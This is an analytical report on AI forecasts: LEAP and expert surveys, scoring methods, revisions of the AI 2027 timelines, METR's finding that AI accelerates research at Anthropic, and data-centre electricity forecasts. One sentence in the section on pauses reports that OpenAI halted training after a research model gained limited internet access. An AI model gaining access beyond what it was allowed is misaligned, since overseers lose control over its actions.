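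The superforecasters gave acceleration an 18% chance if the test succeeded and an 8% chance overall. To be consistent, they can't put the test's chance of success above 8/18, or about 44%.

The two groups disagreed far more about how acceleration would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. Part of the gap arose because the groups interpreted the scenario differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could match humans in all areas, while the superforecasters were split on this.

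### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three. In the first, respondents predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) as the best match for AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario, and the researchers reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

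In November 2025, readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* raised two objections to its scenario question. The first was that a scenario can be the best match of three without being an accurate description. The more serious objection was that the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. For example, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who is very unsure but whose best guess is 23%.

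One of the report's authors, speaking for himself, accepted the first point and defended the use of probabilities. He argued that nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid", so the researchers had asked people to predict how a group would later judge it, a method called *intersubjective resolution*. This gives the question a definite answer, so researchers can reward people for accuracy. He also pointed out that most LEAP questions are more ordinary.

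The method is reasonable, but a panelist's forecast of a scenario's vote share equals her probability that the scenario will win only if she is sure the panel will be unanimous. If she thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone votes "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does, she expects a 23% share for "rapid" and gives it a 23% chance of winning. If she is certain that the votes will split 30% slow, 47% moderate and 23% rapid, she expects the same share for "rapid" but should be certain that the moderate scenario will win.

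The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for the probability that a scenario would get the most votes. But they showed respondents the earlier vote shares, correctly labelled, so the weights in the two surveys are not independent.

### How the panel revised

In February 2026, LEAP panelists answered a short version of the Karger survey. The median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample. Median growth forecasts for 2030 were similar in the two surveys. Under rapid progress, the LEAP median was 3.0% and the original median was 3.3%, and the overall median was 2.5% in both. The two surveys had different respondents, so the higher weight may not be a revision. The overall growth forecast could stay the same despite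 the higher weight because moving ten percentage points of weight from the slow to the rapid scenario adds only 0.1 × (3.3 − 2.0), or 0.13 percentage points of growth.

A better test came in April and May 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 and compared the answers of the same 264 experts and superforecasters. The question asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is level 8 (of the century) and agriculture is level 9 (of the millennium). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

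Individual forecasts moved more than these averages show, and in both directions. Of the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The superforecasters' most common answer also changed, from technology of the decade to technology of the century.

In the same wave, experts forecast when most LEAP panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Here AGI means a commercially available system that can outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the two medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% around 2057.

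The Forecasting Research Institute's two later waves covered major risks from AI, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and possible benefits, in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. In the second, panelists thought rapid progress could raise life expectancy by ten years.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

AI progress has already caught up with several of LEAP's forecasts. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panelists forecast METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task (measured by how long a human expert needs) that the best AI can complete 80% of the time. The time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

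The experts' forecasts for this benchmark are also hard to reconcile with each other. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months is a doubling every seven months. At that pace, the time horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert expected this in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. An expert could defend 2030 by predicting a sharp slowdown, but would then need to explain why it would start in 2027.

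A coding forecast was less accurate. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the post that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five. The institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

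In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026, and that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

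Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so the proof alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad. But the proof came only 14 months after the survey. If the chance had been the same every year, a forecast of 20% by the end of 2030 would imply about a 5% chance of a solution that soon.

The forecasts that missed were all too low, but errors in that direction are also the first to show. A forecast for 2030 is proven too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level, which can happen years early, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until 2030. The early results are therefore good evidence that experts underestimated progress in coding and mathematics, but much weaker evidence about their forecasts in general.

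### How much of the slow scenario AI has already passed

By December 2026, AI had exceeded some of the capabilities that the slow scenario describes for the end of 2030. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run labs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts this for mathematics. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so AI has probably reached the scenario's level for freelance programming.

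Other parts of the slow scenario are harder to judge. AI writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting, and whether a novel needs that is partly a matter of taste. The scenario also includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes, and a mathematical proof is not evidence about what robots can do.

In 2025, people disagreed about how far AI was from the slow scenario. Critics of the LEAP question said the scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, which left people who expected AI to stagnate with nothing suitable to choose. The LEAP author replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached it. Two forecasters could therefore have given "slow" the same weight even if one expected almost no progress and the other expected five years of it.

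A forecaster should now give the slow scenario less weight than in 2025 but can't rule it out, because the panel in 2030 will choose the best overall match and might still choose "slow" if robots have hardly improved. Respondents in the Karger study who departed from the written scenarios usually imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Events in 2026 have fit that pattern, at least in mathematics. Separate weights for cognitive and physical abilities would make the next revision much easier to interpret.

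### Experts in an altered history

One way to deal with disagreement is to trust whichever group has the better record. Tetlock and colleagues tested how much such a record depends on how history happened to go. They rescored their old forecasts of nuclear proliferation and nuclear war as if certain events had turned out differently.

The proliferation experts' advantage over non-experts would have been slightly larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022. It would have been a little smaller, but would have remained, if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired them as well.

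In 1997 the experts gave an average chance of 5% to the use of nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. No such use occurred, so the experts got the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. A nuclear war in those ten years would have reversed the result, with the experts scoring 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that, as a matter of logic, whoever thinks a disaster less likely will look better until it happens.

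The same will be true of the two groups in the METR pilot. Suppose a superforecaster gives an extreme event a 0.5% chance and an expert gives it 18%. If the event doesn't happen, the superforecaster's Brier score is almost 0 and the expert's is 0.03. If it does, their scores are 0.99 and 0.67. Tetlock and colleagues recommend *logarithmic scoring* for catastrophes, under which a forecaster's penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability she gave to what happened. If the event happened, the superforecaster's penalty would be 5.3 and the expert's 1.7. The penalty grows without limit as the probability given to an event that happens approaches zero.

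## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' later revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story, told in short dated instalments, of how AI might develop from 2025 to the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, published it with four co-authors on 3 April 2025. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In one ending the race to build stronger AI continues, and in the other it slows down.

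The authors called the story their best guess at what might happen, but also only one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note to clarify that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

A technology can't arrive before today but may take decades, so a forecaster's probabilities usually have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the median past the most likely year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes an extreme example, in which Eli Lifland gave full automation of coding a 10% chance by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

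AI 2027 may also have a fast timeline because its authors wrote it one period at a time, each following from the one before. Suppose such a story has ten steps, each with a 20% chance of a six-month delay. At every step the most likely outcome is no delay, so the writer includes none. But the chance of no delays at all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the average total delay is a year.

### The milestones and the medians

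The authors have published forecasts for several milestones:

- *Automated Coder*: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In 2025 the authors used a similar but slightly more demanding milestone, the *superhuman coder*.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: the company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
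- *AGI*, which they also call Top-Expert-Dominating AI: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These are the medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland since the scenario came out:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
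| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI 2027 authors' forecasts moved later for most of 2025 and earlier throughout 2026, unlike the energy projections that agencies revised in one direction for years. Their largest revisions predated the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

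Newspapers made the revisions of 2025 look larger than they were. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". But 2027 had been their most likely year, while the later date was the output of a new model. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had made this comparison and had also attributed the model's default output to Kokotajlo, when it used Lifland's settings. Lifland's median for the coding milestone had moved from 2030 to early 2032. This was a revision of about two years, or slightly more allowing for the new milestone being easier, but the newspaper's readers would have inferred about five.

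### The first model and its critics

The authors published a forecasting model alongside the scenario. One version of it started from METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and calculated when that horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. They gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time, and another 40% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

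In mid-2025 a computational physicist went through the code and published a long critique, mostly of that second curve. With the authors' central estimate, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.6, and so on. The doublings form a geometric series, so infinitely many of them fit into

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in a little under four years, regardless of its starting value or the task length required of a superhuman coder. When another reader changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

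The 10% figure mattered more than almost anything else in the model, yet the authors had treated it as certain. They had some general reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth, for example that someone who can do a one-month project needs few extra skills for a two-month one. But those reasons support many curves, not specifically one that becomes infinite in 45 months.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published. He accepted some of its points and agreed to drop one argument for the faster curve. He also gave the 10% figure a range in a revised model, but he still disagreed about method. The authors also pointed out they had mostly finished the scenario before METR published its time-horizon graph, so the graph had not determined their dates. This is a fair defence of the scenario, but it also means the model gave the dates less independent support than readers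 may have assumed.

The authors' personal forecasts were already more cautious than the model's. Two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, while Lifland said 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong or leave something out. In July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections to the model and evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools can slow programmers down.

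### From the December 2025 model to the evidence of early 2026

At the end of 2025 the authors replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the period before full automation.

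This was a change to the conditional model, since nothing in particular had happened that December. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own median forecasts for AGI hardly moved when the new model appeared. Kokotajlo's went from 2030 to December 2030. Lifland's stayed at 2035 because he had already changed his forecast in November, after seeing the model's intermediate results.

In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed course, citing newly tested AI models, a revised version of METR's measurements and the rapid commercial growth of coding agents. In January, the forecasters had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

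Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle with 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Tripling the task length takes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), so at four months per doubling, this change made his forecast more than six months earlier.

Even with these changes, a constant doubling time doesn't produce Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028. The time horizon at 80% reliability was about 1.5 hours that April, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Growing from 1.5 to 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings, or 41 months, which gives a date of autumn 2029. His median therefore depended on the doublings getting faster, the assumption the physicist had attacked.

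### Coding speed-up and revenue

By August 2026 the authors thought the time horizon had serious weaknesses as a basis for the forecast. Nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite number was right, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. The authors kept the time horizon as a starting point but added two others: *coding uplift* (how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers) and the leading AI company's revenue.

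They explain the uplift method with a simple model that has only three inputs. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Then

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. The part of the uplift above 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

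| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |

The required uplift is the hardest of the three inputs to observe, but it matters least. It is 32x in the full AI Futures Model, and using that figure adds less than four months to the forecast. Today's uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. Anthropic's staff estimated 4x in an April 2026 survey, while an earlier METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement between the two estimates.

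The doubling time also comes mainly from Anthropic's staff, who reported 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling about every two months. But the first figure is the median answer from a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a different kind of average from a later survey. The authors lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

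For the revenue method, the authors fitted a curve relating the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so they gave uplift the most weight.

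Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share the rest of the model, including how fast capabilities grow, and the same person chose the inputs for each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

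His full forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple model's. In the full model, uplift grows faster as AI gets closer to doing every coding task, and AI also speeds up the research that improves it.

Lifland's median was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's. He thought that data for training AI might be a bottleneck, and he still allowed for unknown mistakes in the model. When a reader asked about the gap, he answered on the AI Futures Project's blog that the biggest difference outside the model's inputs was "vibes-level". Given the progress in coding agents, 2027 or 2028 felt right to Kokotajlo but too soon to Lifland. The model is little help in choosing between their forecasts on that point.

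### Rescaling the scenario

The authors also use the scenario as a forecasting tool. They compare its dated predictions with events, estimate how fast the world is moving relative to the scenario, and stretch the remaining timeline to match. If the scenario has AI reaching a benchmark score after 12 months and it actually takes 16, progress on that measure is 75% as fast as in the scenario.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they estimated 70–90% and mostly used 75%. Some of the increase may be because they had stopped counting the older predictions about benchmarks and computing power.

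At 75%, they said, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This requires a starting date and a date for the milestone in the story. If the clock starts in April 2025 and the story reaches full coding automation at the beginning of January 2027, when its rapid takeoff begins, the story takes 21 months. Then

21 / 0.75 = 28 months

which leads to August 2027. A 60% pace gives 35 months, or March 2028, which agrees with the authors' "early 2028". Their full range of 70–90% runs from October back to March 2027. The choice of milestone matters too, because placing it in March 2027 instead of January moves the 75% result from August to late October.

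The method assumes that the pace so far will continue. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the world would have covered 12 months of the scenario by August 2026, 16 months after publication, with nine left before the Automated Coder. If those nine months went at half the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in February 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo had reasons to doubt a constant pace, because they had expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down and AI to speed up research.

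It also assumes that everything in the scenario progresses at the same speed. Speeds already varied widely in the February grading. When the authors averaged over categories of prediction, they got between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%.

The clearest mismatch is in Chinese government policy. In a section titled "China Wakes Up", AI 2027 has the government bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and prioritise acquiring computing power for them. The authors concluded in August that this had not happened. Adjusting the timeline for a slower pace makes little sense here, because centralising an industry is a government decision that need not depend on how good the models are. Someone applying the method strictly could still argue that, at a 75% pace, an event from June 2026 isn't due until about November. The scenario did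 better on the technology. It put the best Chinese models six months behind the American ones, and the authors estimated in August that the gap was about seven months.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), has a similar record. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the scenario's technical forecasts held up, while most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. This is a good reason to apply the pace method only to technical predictions. The authors' estimate includes a survey of how much the public thinks about AI, which was their biggest miss. Public worry about AI doesn't make it improve faster, so leaving out that survey would make the estimate more useful for dating technical milestones.

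Some technical measures have also run behind the scenario while others have run ahead of it. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI inside OpenAI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of internal tasks it could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* projects. Yet by November the scenario's authors thought that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. That means 24 months of projected progress in 19 months, a pace of about 126%. In August they had judged the same kind of speed-up to be well behind their other measures.

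### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Until August 2026, the authors had not settled whether their forecasts were unconditional or assumed that nobody would slow AI down. Their supplementary material implied that the forecasts were unconditional, while some authors were explicitly assuming no slowdown. They then decided to make all future forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which rules out, for example, government intervention to slow it.

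This makes their forecasts easier to compare, because readers no longer have to wonder whether Lifland's later date reflects harder engineering or stricter laws. It also helps a government deciding whether to intervene, which needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. But part of any change since April may come from settling the condition, and the authors don't separate out that part.

They no longer forecast the chance or length of a slowdown. Suppose someone accepts Kokotajlo's 50% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2027, but also sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will delay it beyond 2030. Her unconditional probability for November 2027 is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. Her unconditional median is the date by which the conditional forecast reaches 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%. In Kokotajlo's distribution, that date falls between November 2027 (50%) and April 2030 (90%).

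The condition has already failed slightly. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training on 18 August 2026, two days after the new forecasts came out, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. Together the pauses lasted less than a month and covered one company, and the first covered only part of its training. Nobody could detect their effect in a forecast whose 10–90% range spans more than three years. But after a year-long pause across the industry, an evaluator would have to estimate when the Automated Coder would have arrived without it.

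### The revision of November 2026

The August forecasts lasted less than three months. On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the main evidence, a plot of test scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones. From about October 2025, the scores rise roughly twice as fast. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

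Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland recalls, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, that his own median had been around 2030.

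They calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One way to get this number is to take 80% of a twofold speed-up in proportional terms, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Under Kokotajlo's August model, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November had been less than 4%, and it had been even lower under the other authors' models.

To update the model, they applied Bayes' rule by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, because growth from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November is slower than was typical of the futures that matched only the November figure.

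A model that gave what happened less than a 4% chance may be wrong, in which case its few simulations that match what happened are a poor guide to the future. The authors looked for the fault but could not reach a firm conclusion. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The latest of these dates came from extending the staff's own estimates of their speed-up. Their 2027 forecast therefore doesn't depend on the February result, but nearly all the methods rely on evidence from one company.

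Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about the 80%, including the evidence that METR found most convincing. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80%, the most important number, partly on trust. The speedup due to AI also varies across METR's range, from about 1.2x if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before to about 2.4x if it is 3 times as fast.

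Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later came to think that people were reading too much into them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration, whereas METR had ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training. If he is right, the acceleration will fade once a company can no longer expand its experiments so quickly, and extrapolating it through 2027 is a mistake.

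His other objection is to the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AGI. People who expect AGI to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think it will then lack data from other kinds of work. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. This is a strong objection to the 35–65% estimate for AGI, but it doesn't affect the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

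Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction, but his view is closer to that of the scenario's authors. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderately more confident that progress will continue to accelerate afterwards. The second depends on whether AI improves itself fast enough to keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the authors' revision but still put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He had expected METR's result, and thought many people were belatedly reacting to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

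The November forecast has a deadline of the end of 2027, earlier than almost any other long-range AI forecast. But its authors published it with a call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies do as they ask, the forecast's condition won't be met, and nobody will find out directly whether the forecast was right.

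## Forecasts of data-centre power and computing capacity

The computing power AI companies will have in 2030 depends on how many data centres developers finish and how much electricity those sites can get. Many forecasters start from a list of planned sites and then estimate how much of what is planned will be built.

### Weighting a project pipeline

EPRI sorts planned American data centres into three stages, and its February 2026 study assumed that these shares of each would be running by 2030:

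| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | Most | All | All |
| Advanced planning | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Early planning | None | 10% | 30% |
| Share of US electricity in 2030 | 9% | 13% | 17% |

The three results imply roughly how large the planning stages are. The low case of 380 TWh is 9% of about 4,200 TWh, and the high case of 790 TWh is 17% of about 4,650 TWh, so the medium case must be about 575 TWh. Let A be the electricity that all the projects in advanced planning would use in 2030, and E the same for early planning. Moving from medium to high adds a quarter of A and a fifth of E. Moving from low to medium adds half of A and a tenth of E, if we ignore the few construction sites that the low case leaves out. In TWh,

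0.25A + 0.20E = 215

0.50A + 0.10E = 195

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives 0.30E = 235, so E is about 780 TWh and A about 235 TWh. Early-stage projects also contribute 0.30E to the high case, so they account for 235 of the 410 TWh between the low and high cases. This estimate is rough. If the medium share is really 12.5% or 13.5%, early-stage projects could account for 40% to 73% of the gap.

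By this estimate, the forecast rises by about 78 TWh if the share of early-stage projects that get built increases by ten percentage points, and by about 23 TWh if the share of advanced projects does. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to early-stage projects, which planners know least about. The number of these that move into advanced planning each year would be a useful signpost.

EPRI lowers all the shares together in its low case, which is reasonable because expensive credit or a shortage of transformers would delay every kind of project. Its wide range makes sense only if the same few causes can stop many projects at once. If 1,000 equal-sized projects each had an independent 50% chance of completion, the share completed would almost certainly fall between 45% and 55%, a far narrower range than EPRI's.

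EPRI ends its scenarios in 2030 because project timelines and hardware makers' plans give some view of the next three to five years. What happens later depends mostly on projects that nobody has announced.

### Duplicate and speculative requests

Requests for grid connections are a much worse guide than a list of sites sorted by stage. In Texas, requests rose from about 48 GW in 2023 to more than 474 GW in 2026, according to Reuters' *Texas' halt on powering data centers reflects US reckoning over 'ghost' demand*. Total peak demand on the main Texas grid was about 78 GW in May 2026. Nationally, developers have requested 1,066 GW for data centres, equal to about 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to serving about 28% of the requested power, according to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* (2026).

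Many of the requests are duplicates. A developer who doesn't know which utility can deliver power soonest may apply to several and build wherever the first connection comes through. If the developer applies to three utilities for the same 500 MW project, each sees a serious customer, and their forecasts together include 1,500 MW of demand. If the three are equally likely to win the project, each should count 167 MW, but a utility can do that only if it knows about the other two applications, and developers have little reason to mention them. Other applicants are speculators who have no customer for a data centre and hope to sell land with a grid connection.

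PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Virginia, uses set rules to discount requests for data-centre power. *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) describes the rules for the 2026 forecast. PJM counts a project as firm only if the developer has signed an electric service obligation or a construction commitment. It assumes that a new site takes at least 36 months to reach full demand and then uses 70% of its stated capacity, unless the utility can support a higher figure. A firm request for 1,000 MW therefore adds 700 MW to the forecast after three years, and about 233 MW after the first year if demand climbs steadily. PJM excludes projects without a signed commitment from the near-term years and counts them at a reduced weight later. It also compares the total with national projections.

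ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, calculated from utilities' data that peak demand would reach 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. When it published this forecast in April 2026, it said it expected less growth. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state's regulators two replacement methods. The first was to calculate what share of the large computing sites due to be running by March 2026 actually were, and apply that share to the rest of the list. The second was to use the results of "Batch Zero", a joint study in which ERCOT sorts all large requests by how far they have advanced.

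The regulators chose Batch Zero in June and told ERCOT to use only the most mature group, called Base Load. Roughly 450 GW had been requested, and ERCOT (2026) expected about 100 GW of that to qualify for either Base Load or the next group, which ERCOT still has to study.

Both methods have a weakness when used to forecast 2032. The success rate of sites due by early 2026 is weak evidence about sites due six years later, which have had less time to fail or to find customers. Batch Zero, by contrast, leaves out projects that are immature now but could easily be running by 2032. US officials made the same kind of error when they underestimated how many new missile launchers the Soviet Union would start.

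Utilities have also begun to ask developers for money. Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, started requiring collateral, and its tally of highly probable data-centre demand fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW in half a year. AEP Ohio's pipeline fell by more than half after the state introduced rules that included study fees of up to $100,000. A request backed by a deposit is better evidence of demand than a free one, because speculators are much less likely to pay. But some of the demand that disappeared was real. Some developers who left Ohio's queue may have taken their projects to another state, where they would appear as new demand.

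In August 2026 the governor of Texas froze new grid connections for data centres and ordered an audit of who ultimately owns each proposed site. The audit should help expose duplicate proposals filed through different companies. But the freeze also delays real projects, so a forecast that assumed developers could keep connecting at the usual pace may now be wrong for a reason unrelated to its estimate of demand.

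### From terawatt-hours to gigawatts

The IEA forecasts data-centre electricity for the whole world. In its 2025 Base Case, consumption rises from 415 TWh in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Three other cases vary the assumptions, and by 2035 they are far apart:

| Case | Assumptions | Electricity use in 2035 |
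|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, fewer bottlenecks in supply chains and grids | About 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Growth and efficiency gains similar to those of the past five years | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for computing, met by more efficient hardware, software and buildings | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption of AI, tighter bottlenecks | About 700 TWh |

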